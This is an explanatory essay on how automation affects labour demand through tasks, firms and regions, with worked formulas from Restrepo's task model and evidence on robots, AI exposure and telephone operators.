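# How the effect of automation on labour demand depends on tasks and firms

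## Automation, tasks and the demand for labour

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before, such as welding car bodies or running a payroll. People have long worried about its effect on employment (Keynes was writing about "technological unemployment" in 1930), and economists usually treat this as a question about labour demand, the amount of labour that employers want to hire at given wages. Automation has two opposing effects on labour demand. The employer no longer needs people for the work that the machine does, but the machine also lowers the employer's costs, so the firm can charge less, sell more and hire people for the work that remains.

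Research on industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint or assemble without a human operator, has found both increases and decreases in employment. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 increased their hours of work by about 11 per cent relative to similar firms that bought none. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that US regions whose industries adopted robots lost jobs relative to other regions. These findings are compatible because the first paper compares firms and the second compares regions, and a firm can grow while the region around it loses jobs. Explaining how this happens requires a more exact account of what a machine takes over.

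### Tasks and occupations

Machines take over individual tasks, but rarely whole jobs. A task is a single step in production that a worker or a machine can carry out. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the example of a smartphone. Its production includes designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling the parts, checking the quality, tracking stock, and advertising, shipping and selling the finished phone. The analyst chooses how finely to divide production into tasks, so assembly could count as one task or fifty.

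In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) describes an occupation as a bundle of tasks. An occupation's task composition is the mix of tasks in that bundle. The distinction between occupations and tasks matters in practice because statistical offices count people by occupation, while machines take over individual tasks. An occupation that loses one task in ten to a machine keeps its name in the statistics, even though its work has changed and it may employ more people.

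For each task the firm picks the cheaper method, labour or capital, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this choice as the core of the task framework. Suppose that a welder costs 30 euros an hour and makes ten welds in that time, so that a weld costs 3 euros. A robot that makes ten welds an hour at a full cost of 20 euros brings the price of a weld down to 2 euros, and the firm automates. In general it does so when

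*w / a* > *r / b*,

where *w* is the hourly wage, *a* the worker's output per hour, *r* the hourly cost of the machine and *b* the machine's output per hour. Technical ability is therefore not enough. A robot that welds perfectly well at 4 euros a weld stays in the supplier's catalogue until robots get cheaper or wages rise. And the saving matters as well as the fact of automation, because the one euro saved on each weld is what pays for any cut in the price of the product.

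The framework usually treats workers and machines as perfect substitutes within a narrow task. Restrepo defends this assumption as reasonable for a welding robot or software that takes sales orders, but he allows that the machine may require other workers, such as engineers who maintain the software, and that customers may prefer to deal with a person.

### Automation, augmentation and more of the same machines

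Augmentation is technology that makes workers more productive in tasks they keep, instead of automating those tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference with electricians. An electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper finishes the installation sooner but still installs the cable. A robot that installs cable by itself automates the task. Other technologies, such as fibre-optic networks and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied, create tasks that no electrician had before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting rise in labour demand a reinstatement effect, because it brings workers back into production as automation moves them out.

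Technology that augments workers can still reduce their employment or wages. If electricians with better tools can install twice as much cable, and customers want only a little more cable than before, then the price of installation falls and employers need fewer electricians or pay them less. *Tasks at work* explicitly warns against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside labour, and against presuming that whatever augments workers must raise their wages. Automation is not always bad for workers, since it can leave a firm with more employees than it had, as the French adopters show.

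Other investment leaves the division of tasks between workers and machines unchanged. A factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor, or its conveyor with a faster one, takes no task away from a worker, because a machine was already doing it. Restrepo places such spending at the intensive margin, meaning better or more machines for tasks already mechanised. Automation happens at the extensive margin, where machines take over tasks that workers were doing. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company's balance sheet may list both a welding robot and a faster conveyor as industrial equipment. A researcher who measures automation by the value of that equipment will count both.

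### What an exposure score measures

Many studies, especially those on AI, rely on exposure, a score for how far a technology could do or speed up the tasks of a job, rather than on observing machines in use. The economist Michael Webb built such a score by measuring how closely the wording of patents for robots, software and AI overlaps with descriptions of what people do in each occupation. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes another, for which human annotators and the language model GPT-4 rated over 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of the work done in each occupation. The preferred version of that score is based on whether access to GPT-4 could cut the time for a task by half. It does not distinguish between tasks that workers may keep and do faster and tasks that may be on their way to full automation.

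Exposure has a different meaning for regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the national increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry, multiply it by the share of local workers in that industry, and add up the results. If 30 per cent of a town's workers are in car plants, where robots have increased by ten per thousand workers nationally, and the rest work in industries without robots, the town's exposure is three robots per thousand workers. This figure is calculated from the town's mix of industries rather than from a count of its robots, and it assumes that car plants there use robots about as intensively as car plants elsewhere.

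After exposure of either kind, a firm still has to adopt the technology and then reassign tasks to it before employment can change. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) rightly treats these as separate stages, because a technology can stall at any of them.

### From the task to the country

Researchers measure the effects of automation at the level of the task, occupation, firm, industry, region or country. A small invented example shows how the measured effect changes at broader levels.

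Two firms, A and B, make steel chairs. Each sells 100 chairs a day and employs 100 people, of whom 20 are welders. Firm A buys robots that do all its welding. It now needs 80 people instead of 100 for every 100 chairs, a fall that economists call the displacement effect. Its costs drop, it lowers its price, and its sales rise to 140 chairs a day, so it now employs 112 people. The hiring that comes with the extra sales is the scale effect, and here it outweighs the displacement effect. Some of the new customers would not have bought a chair at the old price, but most used to buy from B, which now sells 70 chairs a day and employs 70 people.

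In this example, the effect of automation on employment depends on whether it is measured for a task, an occupation, a firm or the industry. Demand for labour in welding at firm A fell to zero. Across the two firms, welders lost 26 of their 40 jobs, while other occupations gained eight. The firm that automated grew by 12 per cent, but the industry shrank by 9 per cent, from 200 workers to 182. When one firm grows at the expense of its competitors, this is called business stealing, and it explains how automation can increase employment at the firms that adopt it while reducing employment in their industry.

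The example also shows how the usual comparison of adopters (firms that have started to use the technology) with non-adopters can mislead. A grew by 12 per cent and B shrank by 30 per cent, a gap of 42 percentage points, most of which comes from B's loss. Restrepo makes the general point that such comparisons pick up the movement of sales between firms even when that movement leaves total employment unchanged.

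The effect on local employment also depends on where the firms are. If A and B are in the same town, the town loses 18 factory jobs, and its shops and builders lose some business too. If B is abroad, the town gains 12 jobs and the losses occur in another country. The result for a single region can also depend on which jobs are counted. Restrepo cites work on Germany in which each additional robot reduced a region's manufacturing employment by about two jobs, but total regional employment did not fall, because young people entering the labour market found work in business services.

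Automation can also raise labour demand in the country as a whole by lowering prices. People who pay less for a chair have money left to spend on other things, and the firms that supply those things may hire. This is part of the productivity effect, the rise in labour demand across the economy that occurs because automation raises total output. Comparisons between regions largely miss this effect, because a benefit that reaches all regions equally creates no difference between them. To get a national figure from regional estimates, researchers need a model of how regions trade with one another, and the accuracy of the figure depends on that model.

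### How researchers look for causes

Even at a single level of analysis, comparing firms with and without robots provides only weak evidence of how robots affect employment. Firms with many orders buy machines and hire people in the same year, and the orders may explain both. Studies commonly use two methods to address this problem.

An event study lines firms up by the year they automated, called year zero, and compares their employment with that of firms that did not automate, separately for each year before and after. The estimates for the years after year zero show how the effect builds up or fades. The estimates for the years before are a check on the comparison, which *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller, 2023) likens to a placebo test. They should be close to zero, because a machine cannot affect employment before it arrives. If the adopters were already growing faster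 three years before they bought the machine, their growth afterwards may be a continuation of that trend. Passing this test does not rule out other causes, though. A firm that wins a large contract and buys robots to fulfil it will pass, even though the contract may be the real reason for the hiring.

An instrument is an outside source of variation in adoption. Ideally, researchers would give randomly chosen firms discounts on machinery and track their employment. Nobody has done this for industrial machinery on any scale, so economists look for events that come close. *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with two French firms, one of which imports 80 per cent of its machines from Italy and the other 20 per cent. When Italian machines become better or cheaper, the first firm has more reason to automate, and that reason is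 unrelated to demand for its own products. The researcher isolates the part of each firm's investment that such events predict and tests whether employment changes with it. Economists call this a shift-share instrument because it combines a shift (the change in Italian machines) with a share (the proportion of its machines that each firm imports from Italy).

The method assumes that the outside event affects employment only through adoption, which the data cannot fully confirm. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the spread of robots in European industries to predict their spread in the same American industries. This removes causes specific to the United States, such as bad labour relations in one industry. It would not remove a shock that hit the same industry in both Europe and the United States, such as a surge of Chinese imports that both eliminated jobs and pushed firms to automate. They test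 for several such shocks and conclude that these do not explain their result.

### Two views of what automating firms do

The main disagreement in the field is over where the losses from automation fall. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two views, which they label "negative" and "positive", although the labels are not ideal because both views include gains as well as losses.

On the negative view, a firm that automates replaces people with machines in some tasks, so it cuts jobs and wages come under pressure. The wider economy then makes up for part of the loss, and the survey describes two ways this might happen. In a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo published in 2016, lower wages make it profitable to invent new tasks in which people do better than machines, and labour demand recovers until machines can do those tasks as well as people. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and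 Charles Jones, labour demand recovers because workers become scarce relative to machines. Production needs both automated and human tasks, so as the number of machines grows and the number of workers does not, the work that still requires people becomes the bottleneck and keeps its price. Economists call this mechanism Baumol's cost disease.

On the positive view, a firm that automates becomes more productive, charges less for the same quality, sells more and hires. Its competitors then lose sales, and some shrink or close. Total employment may still fall if the competitors lose more jobs than the adopters add. But when many of those competitors are foreign, the adopters' own country can gain jobs overall. Aghion and colleagues therefore argue that a country that taxes robots on its own may end up with fewer industrial jobs, because its firms would lose customers to foreign rivals.

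A fall in employment in a region with many robots is consistent with both views. The automating firms may have dismissed people without job gains nearby to make up for it, or they may have grown while neighbouring firms lost more jobs than the automating firms added. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own regional estimates for France, so they turn to data on single firms. But growth at the automating firms is also consistent with some models built on displacement. In Restrepo's version of the task model, an adopter whose customers respond strongly to price expands at its competitors' expense even though machines have displaced some of its workers. Its expansion is therefore weak evidence about wages and employment in the country as a whole.

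## When a firm that automates hires more people and when fewer

Restrepo's version of the task model combines the displacement effect and the scale effect in a formula for the employment of a firm that automates, relative to similar firms that have not. The formula leaves out the effect of the firm's growth on its competitors.

### How the model assigns tasks

In the model, a firm gives each task to the cheapest producer, as in the welding example, but it chooses among several kinds of worker as well as machines and software. For some tasks no machine exists yet, so workers do them whatever the wage. This divides the whole production process among the different kinds of worker and capital.

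Machines may take over moderately complex tasks while people keep the simplest ones. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) rank tasks by complexity and show that this happens when low-skilled workers are cheap and machines are expensive to use on the simplest tasks. For example, a hotel may run its bookings on software while some people clean the rooms and others manage the hotel. A minimum wage makes this pattern less likely because it raises the cost of the workers who would otherwise keep the simplest tasks.

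Restrepo defines labour's task share as the part of the production process that workers carry out, with each task weighted by its importance. Capital's task share is the rest. When a new automation technology lets machines do some of the workers' tasks, those tasks move from labour's share to capital's.

In older models of production, tasks could not move from workers to machines, so economists had to treat a robot as a general improvement in the productivity of capital. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in those models such an improvement always raises the real wages of every group of workers. When tasks can move, the same robot can make some workers worse off.

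### The formula and its terms

For a firm with one kind of worker, the percentage change in employment is

change in employment = (*ε* − *λ*) × *g* − *d*,

where *ε* is the demand elasticity, *λ* the substitution between tasks, *g* the productivity gain and *d* the displaced task share. The productivity gain is itself a product of three numbers,

*g* = *s* × *d* × *c*,

where *s* is the labour share and *c* the cost saving per automated task.

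The displaced task share *d* is the proportion of labour's tasks that machines take over. In the model, it equals the proportion of working hours previously spent on those tasks. If welders worked a tenth of all hours at a factory and robots now do all the welding, *d* is 10 per cent. The formula subtracts *d* in full as the displacement effect.

The cost saving *c* is the percentage by which the cost of an automated task falls. If a weld used to cost 3 euros and now costs 2, *c* is roughly a third. The productivity gain is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole product. It is much smaller than *c* because only some of labour's tasks became cheaper and labour is only part of the product's cost.

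The demand elasticity *ε* determines how much the productivity gain raises sales. Restrepo assumes that the firm passes the whole gain on to its customers, so the price falls by *g* per cent and the firm sells *ε* × *g* per cent more units. The scale effect is the labour needed to produce these extra units.

The remaining term, *λ*, measures how readily the firm uses more of a task that has become cheaper and less of the others. A chair maker whose welds have become cheaper may redesign its chairs with more welds and fewer bolts, and will then need fewer people to tighten bolts. If *λ* is zero, the firm uses tasks in fixed proportions, whatever they cost. Acemoglu and colleagues set *λ* at 0.5, an estimate from Danish manufacturing. At that value, when one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, the firm uses about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. This substitution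 is normally small compared with the scale effect, because a chair can use only so many welds.

### A worked example

Take a firm with 1,000 employees and a labour share of 0.6. It automates a tenth of labour's tasks and saves 30 per cent on each. The figure of 30 per cent is the one that Acemoglu and colleagues use, and it comes from estimates for industrial robots in American manufacturing. (They apply it to other sectors as well, for lack of better data.) The productivity gain is

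0.6 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.018,

or 1.8 per cent. A machine that does a tenth of the work for 30 per cent less has lowered the price of the product by less than 2 per cent.

Suppose first that the demand elasticity is 3. The firm cuts its price by 1.8 per cent and sells 5.4 per cent more units, so its revenue rises by 3.6 per cent. The extra output requires 54 more people. Substitution towards the automated tasks removes 9 jobs and displacement removes 100, which leaves the firm with 945 employees, a fall of 5.5 per cent.

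With a demand elasticity of 8, the same machine raises orders by 14.4 per cent. The scale effect adds 144 jobs and the losses are still 9 and 100, so employment rises by 3.5 per cent, to 1,035.

Revenue per employee rises by about 9 per cent in both cases, even though the firm's productivity improves by only 1.8 per cent. Companies and statisticians often use revenue per employee to measure productivity, but Restrepo warns against this because the figure also rises when a firm simply replaces labour with capital. The labour share falls by about 9 per cent in both cases, from 0.6 to roughly 0.55. Demand elasticity determines whether the firm hires or cuts jobs, but it does not affect this fall.

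Somewhere between 3 and 8 lies the elasticity at which employment stays the same. Setting the change in employment to zero gives

(*ε* − *λ*) × *s* × *d* × *c* = *d*.

The displaced task share appears on both sides and cancels, so the break-even elasticity is

*ε* = *λ* + 1 / (*s* × *c*) = 0.5 + 1 / (0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 6.1.

The share of labour's tasks that a firm automates affects how much its employment changes but not whether employment rises or falls, at least when that share is small. A firm that automates 2 per cent of labour's tasks needs the same demand elasticity to avoid job losses as one that automates 10 per cent. An exposure score is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm's employment will rise or fall.

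The value of 6.1 depends on the numbers in the example and on the assumption that *d* is the same whatever the state of demand. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops the second assumption and simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either people or AI workers. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rises by only 0.7 points, and at 8 by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case, but firms that can grow put it into new positions, while firms that cannot grow use it to replace existing employees. Displacement therefore falls as demand becomes more elastic, and human employment holds up at an elasticity well below 6.1. At an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring rather than dismissal accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs that people lose on average,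 so a firm can shrink as the formula describes without many dismissals.

### Workers whose tasks stay the same

The displacement term applies only to the workers whose tasks the machine takes over. For everyone else at the firm, *d* is zero and the change in employment is

(*ε* − *λ*) × *g*,

which is positive whenever demand elasticity exceeds the substitution between tasks. The same expression applies to investment at the intensive margin.

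Suppose the 1,000 employees in the example are 500 production workers and 500 others, all on the same wage. The automated tasks are the same as before, but all of them belonged to the production workers, who therefore lose a fifth of their tasks. The productivity gain is still 1.8 per cent. With a demand elasticity of 8, the firm needs 13.5 per cent more of the other workers, but its employment of production workers falls by 6.5 per cent (13.5 − 20 = −6.5). With an elasticity of 3, employment of the other workers still rises by 4.5 per cent, while employment of production workers falls by 15.5 per cent.

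Production workers therefore lose jobs in both cases, even the one in which the firm grows. Their own break-even elasticity is about 11.6, because they bear all of the displacement but gain no more than their colleagues from the scale effect. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, found this pattern in Danish records that link workers, firms and robots. Firms that adopted robots expanded output and hired technical workers but laid off production workers.

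### So-so automation

A firm gains from automating a task if the machine is even slightly cheaper than the worker, but its employment rises only if the machine is much cheaper. The table varies only the cost saving per task and keeps the other values from the worked example.

| Cost saving per task | Productivity gain | Change in employment, elasticity 3 | Change in employment, elasticity 8 | Break-even elasticity |
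|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | −8.5% | −5.5% | 17.2 |
| 30% | 1.8% | −5.5% | +3.5% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 3.0% | −2.5% | +12.5% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 4.2% | +0.5% | +21.5% | 2.9 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technologies that displace as many workers as better machines do but save firms little money. Firms then have little room to cut prices, so the scale effect is very small. This happens when the workers were already good at the task, or when the machine is only just good enough to undercut them. The usual example is the self-checkout kiosk. According to MIT News, Acemoglu says these kiosks are good for a company's profits and bad for its service workers, with little effect on overall productivity. Customers scan their own shopping, and the shop saves a cashier's wage but has to pay for the kiosks, so grocery prices stay about the same.

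For a given number of displaced tasks, a highly capable machine is better for employment at the firm than a mediocre one. Bloomberg Law's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) extends the argument to AI and reports that Acemoglu fears mediocre tools more than very powerful ones. The comparison depends on holding the number of displaced tasks fixed. A more capable system can usually take over more tasks as well, in which case the displaced share rises along with the cost saving.

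The saving from each task may also shrink as a firm automates more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a firm in which AI does each task at the same cost, but each further task is harder to integrate into the firm's operations. A firm that considers only its own costs keeps automating until the next task would save nothing. At that point, the average automated task saves half as much as the first. A firm could therefore begin with automation that adds jobs and still profit from further automation that removes them.

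### Estimates from firms that bought robots

Researchers can rarely observe the cost saving or the displaced task share, so they infer them from sales and wages. Restrepo does this for European firms that adopted industrial robots. These firms' sales rose by about 20 per cent and their labour share fell by about 10 per cent. He assumes that the demand elasticity is 10, that labour makes up a quarter of total costs, and that robots replace only workers without a college degree, who receive 70 per cent of wages. Under these assumptions, robots displaced those workers from 16.8 per cent of their tasks and cut the cost of the automated tasks by 70 per cent.

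With these figures and a task substitution of 0.5, the formula gives a rise in employment at the adopters of about 8 per cent. Employment rises by about 3 per cent for workers without a degree and by almost 20 per cent for those with one. The total is close to the 10 per cent rise that several of the studies report, but this is not an independent test of the model, because a 20 per cent rise in sales and a 10 per cent fall in the labour share imply an 8 per cent rise in the wage bill whatever the mechanism.

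The estimates are also sensitive to the assumed demand elasticity. Lecture notes by Heckman (2022) on Humlum's study report the same 20 per cent rise in sales at Danish adopters, and an 8 per cent rise in their wage bill. In Humlum's model, the extra sales come from an efficiency gain of around 7 per cent, while Restrepo's figures imply a gain of about 2 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the elasticity, since a 7 per cent gain raises sales by 20 per cent only if the elasticity is a little under 4. Nobody measured either gain directly. In Restrepo's calculation, the wages for the automated tasks made up only about 3 per cent of the firm's total costs, so a 7 per cent gain at such a firm would have to come largely from something other than saved wages, such as better quality or less waste.

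The worked example is also too optimistic for manufacturers that buy most of what goes into their products. Its labour share of 0.6 is a share of value added, which excludes the materials and parts that a firm buys from others. Restrepo's formula treats sales and value added as the same thing, but for these manufacturers they differ greatly. If labour is a quarter of total costs, as he assumes for the robot adopters, a 30 per cent saving per task lowers the final price by much less than in the example, and the break-even elasticity rises from 6.1 to 13.8.

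### How well the assumptions hold

Restrepo's formula adds and subtracts percentages, which works for small changes, but larger changes have to be multiplied. The chair maker in the earlier example lost 20 per cent of its jobs per chair and sold 40 per cent more chairs, so its employment grew by 12 per cent (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12), not 20. In the worked example the error is minor. With a constant demand elasticity, the model's full equations give a fall in employment of 5.8 per cent instead of 5.5 at an elasticity of 3, and a rise of 3.1 per cent instead of 3.5 at an elasticity of 8. The break-even elasticity moves from 6.1 to 6.3. If the firm automates half of labour's tasks, however, the formula predicts 17.5 per cent more jobs at an elasticity of 8, while the full equations give almost no change. The formula therefore overestimates employment, and the error grows with the amount of automation,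 which matters for any technology that might take over a large part of a firm's work at once.

The formula also holds wages constant. This is reasonable for a single firm hiring in a large labour market, and Restrepo notes that average wages did not change at the French firms that adopted robots. He excludes firms large enough to influence local wages. A firm that dominates a small town may have to raise wages to attract more people, which would offset some of the cost saving and weaken the scale effect.

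Wages are much less likely to stay constant when many firms automate the same tasks. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that automation and AI are concentrated in occupations that require similar skills. The jobs that displaced workers could most easily take are therefore exposed too, so employment shifts little between occupations and the main effect is gaps in pay. Customers' incomes may also change. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, displaced workers spend less, which reduces the firms' revenue. The formula leaves this out because it takes total spending as given.

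The assumption that workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task is easier to relax. Restrepo mentions the spinning and weaving machines that replaced skilled artisans but were tended by women and children. Suppose that in the worked example every four hours of displaced work require one hour of minding the machine, and that the 30 per cent saving already allows for the minder's wages. Net displacement is then 7.5 per cent, and the break-even elasticity falls from 6.1 to 4.7. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the model's conclusions hold as long as operators account for only a small share of the cost of an automated task. That condition is plausible for a robot that welds unattended all night, but less so for software whose output an employee has to check line by line.

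The simple formula's least realistic assumption is that all workers are interchangeable. Dividing them into production workers and others, as above, helps only if the workers in each group are alike. Freund and Mann study automation by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a model where workers with the same job title have different skills. In highly exposed occupations such as office and administrative work, workers who specialise in processing information leave and earn less. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating other people stay and earn more, because the job now consists largely of the tasks they do best.

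## How the mix of tasks in a job changes the result

The formula for a single firm includes the share of work that is automated, but the effect on labour demand also depends on which tasks are automated and how they fit in with the rest of the job. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, such as calculating a payroll, which a person can do by following explicit rules. It argued that computers make workers more productive in non-routine tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading a customer. Economists call this the routine-task hypothesis.

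Autor and colleagues estimate that shifts in the mix of tasks within occupations that kept the same name explain more than half of the change in labour demand that computers caused. Task changes within industries and occupations account for 30 to 40 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

The hypothesis predicts which tasks machines will take over, but not whether an occupation will grow or shrink, because most occupations include both routine and non-routine tasks. Later studies often measured an occupation's exposure to automation by its share of routine tasks. This measure treats two occupations with the same share alike, even if workers in only one of them can put the freed hours to good use.

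AI can also do tasks for which nobody has written down explicit rules, such as drafting a good letter. The kinds of tasks that technology could replace had already changed before AI. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared the text of US patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation from 1850 to 2010. Occupations whose manual tasks resembled new patents lost employment throughout the period. Occupations whose cognitive tasks resembled new patents gained employment at first, but lost it from the 1960s onwards.

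### Mean exposure and concentration

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, offer a way to distinguish between jobs that look equally exposed. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When software gets better or cheaper at one task, the worker spends less time on it and more on the others. How much this helps depends on how the improvement is spread across the job, which the model captures with two numbers:

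*m* = sum of *k* × *x* over all tasks,

*V* = sum of *k* × (*x* − *m*)² over all tasks.

Here *x* is the improvement in the software for a task, measured as the fall in the software's quality-adjusted price, and *k* is the importance of that task in the job, with the *k*s adding up to one. The job's mean exposure is *m*, and the concentration of that exposure is *V*, which is zero if software improves equally at every task and large if all the improvement is in a few tasks.

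The number of people in the job then changes by approximately

−*p* × *m* + *q* × *V* + growth of the firm + growth of the economy.

The coefficient *q* cannot be negative, because workers move their hours to the tasks where those hours are now worth most. The sign of *p* is less certain. If software replaces labour within a task more readily than the firm replaces one occupation's work with another's, *p* is positive and mean exposure reduces employment. But a firm that can easily use more accounting, for example, may employ more accountants when accounting becomes cheaper.

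The table applies the formula to jobs with five equally important tasks. The coefficients (*p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5) are invented, and the last column leaves out the growth of the firm and the economy. Improvements are in logarithms, so an improvement of 0.5 means the price of the software falls by 39 per cent, and 1.0 means a fall of 63 per cent.

| Improvement in software | Mean exposure | Concentration | Change in employment |
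|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all five tasks | 0.10 | 0 | −3% |
| 0.5 in one task | 0.10 | 0.04 | −1% |
| 0.2 in all five tasks | 0.20 | 0 | −6% |
| 1.0 in one task | 0.20 | 0.16 | +2% |

The first two jobs have the same mean exposure, but the evenly exposed job shrinks three times as much because its workers can't move their hours to tasks where software has improved less. In the last two rows, the improvement is twice as large. This doubles the loss from mean exposure but quadruples the gain from concentration, which depends on the square of the improvement, so the job with one affected task now grows.

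If software improves at only one task, the mean is *k* × *x* and the concentration is *k* × (1 − *k*) × *x*². Employment therefore rises if

(1 − *k*) × *x* > *p* / *q*.

A mediocre tool reduces employment in the job even if it affects only one task, because the improvement, *x*, is too small. This resembles so-so automation, except that the small improvement also gives the worker little reason to reorganise the working day.

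### Evidence from online résumés

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues needed data on what each firm uses AI for. Surveys record this only in broad categories, so they turned to the online résumés of people who build AI systems for their employers. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 job descriptions. One employee of the bank JPMorgan Chase, for example, had worked on forecasting fraud in car, card and home lending. They then compared the wording of each use with about 20,000 task descriptions from O\*NET and treated the closest 5 per cent of pairs as matches. A task's exposure at a firm is the share of the firm's AI uses that match it, scaled up for firms with many uses.

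The same occupation can therefore have different exposure at different firms. A manager at Walmart, which uses AI mostly to forecast demand and manage supplies, has a different exposure score from a manager at JPMorgan Chase. The data cover about 58 million résumés and 14 million job advertisements at publicly traded companies in the United States. The advertisements go back to 2010, and the main analysis covers 2014 to 2023.

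The researchers used the job advertisements to test whether AI replaced people in these tasks or helped them, comparing tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the usual spread around the average), the skills linked to it made up about 2 per cent less of the firm's requirements five years later. For instance, advertisements for insurance claims adjusters mentioned document-review skills much less often. This suggests that AI was mostly replacing labour in the exposed tasks, though the effect is small and an advertisement is only a rough guide to how people spend their working day.

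The instrument relies on where firms used to recruit. State Street and BNY Mellon are both large custodian banks, which hold securities for investors. State Street traditionally hired from universities in New England, and BNY Mellon from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If more New England graduates later go into AI, State Street can find AI specialists more easily, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Hampole and colleagues use each firm's recruiting pattern from 2005 to 2009 and combine it with the share of each university's graduates who work on AI at other firms. To predict which occupations a firm's AI will affect, they use the exposure of the same tasks to AI at all other firms. This removes cases in which a firm aimed AI at a job because it could not find people to do it.

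The effects became somewhat smaller but remained statistically significant when the researchers dropped the 50 universities with the most graduates in AI, the 50 firms with the most AI staff and all high-tech industries. This check addresses the objection that universities such as MIT and Stanford train many AI specialists and also supply workers to firms that would have grown anyway. The first version of the paper used a different instrument, based on the firms from which a company usually hires, and its estimates were almost the same.

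In the preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's mean exposure reduces its share of employment at the firm by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raises that share by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation that is one standard deviation above average on both measures therefore loses about 7 per cent of its share. At that level of mean exposure, concentration would have to be almost two standard deviations above average to cancel the loss.

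Telemarketers and sales managers have similar mean exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the managers' exposure is concentrated in fewer of their tasks, so the model predicts smaller losses for them. High mean exposure and high concentration usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.67. The expected loss for an occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation above average is therefore about 9.5 per cent rather than 14.5.

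The direction of the concentration effect is better established than its size. Without the instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raises employment by only 1.3 to 1.9 per cent, while the same increase in mean exposure reduces it by 5.7 to 8.7 per cent. Concentration then offsets at most a third of the loss, compared with about half in the preferred estimates. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have too few recorded AI uses to show reliably how exposure is spread across a job.

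A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI adoption also raised its revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points. With this growth included, most occupations changed little in size. Business and financial occupations shrank by 2.2 per cent relative to the average, and legal occupations grew by 7.6 per cent. Food preparation and serving shrank by 4.6 per cent even though AI hardly affects its tasks, because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly than firms that adopted it.

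These figures are relative, so they do not show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The sample also excludes computer occupations and firms not listed on a stock market, and it largely predates generative AI. Liu and colleagues also find, in a much longer record of patents and censuses, that higher mean exposure is associated with falling employment and higher concentration with rising employment. However, they could not observe which firms adopted a technology, and they used a language model to write their descriptions of historical tasks.

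### A small part of the job, or nearly all of it

Liu and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists and the automatic switching equipment that replaced telephone operators. Each automates a single task. If expense reports make up 2 per cent of an economist's job and the improvement is 1.0, the coefficients from the table imply that employment rises by about 0.4 per cent.

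Most of a telephone operator's job was a single task, connecting local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Engineers at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, expected automatic equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. If this task was 80 per cent of the job, an improvement of 1.0 gives a concentration of 0.16, the same as for the job in the table that grew by 2 per cent. But mean exposure is four times as high, at 0.8, and employment falls by 16 per cent.

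The actual fall was much larger. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. The change took minutes in each exchange, and its timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. After a city got dial service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The formula understates this loss because it is an approximation for small changes, and dialling removed the task from the operator's job altogether.

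Some operators, usually older and more experienced women, stayed to handle the harder work of long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. There was not enough of this work to occupy most of the others. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow operators from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. Ten years later, women from cities that had introduced dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those from other cities, a difference of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women still in work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

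Young women who entered the labour market later did not have lower employment rates. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and others went into restaurant work. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Employment in an occupation can therefore collapse without a fall in the city's overall employment, but much of the harm fell on the women who already had the job.

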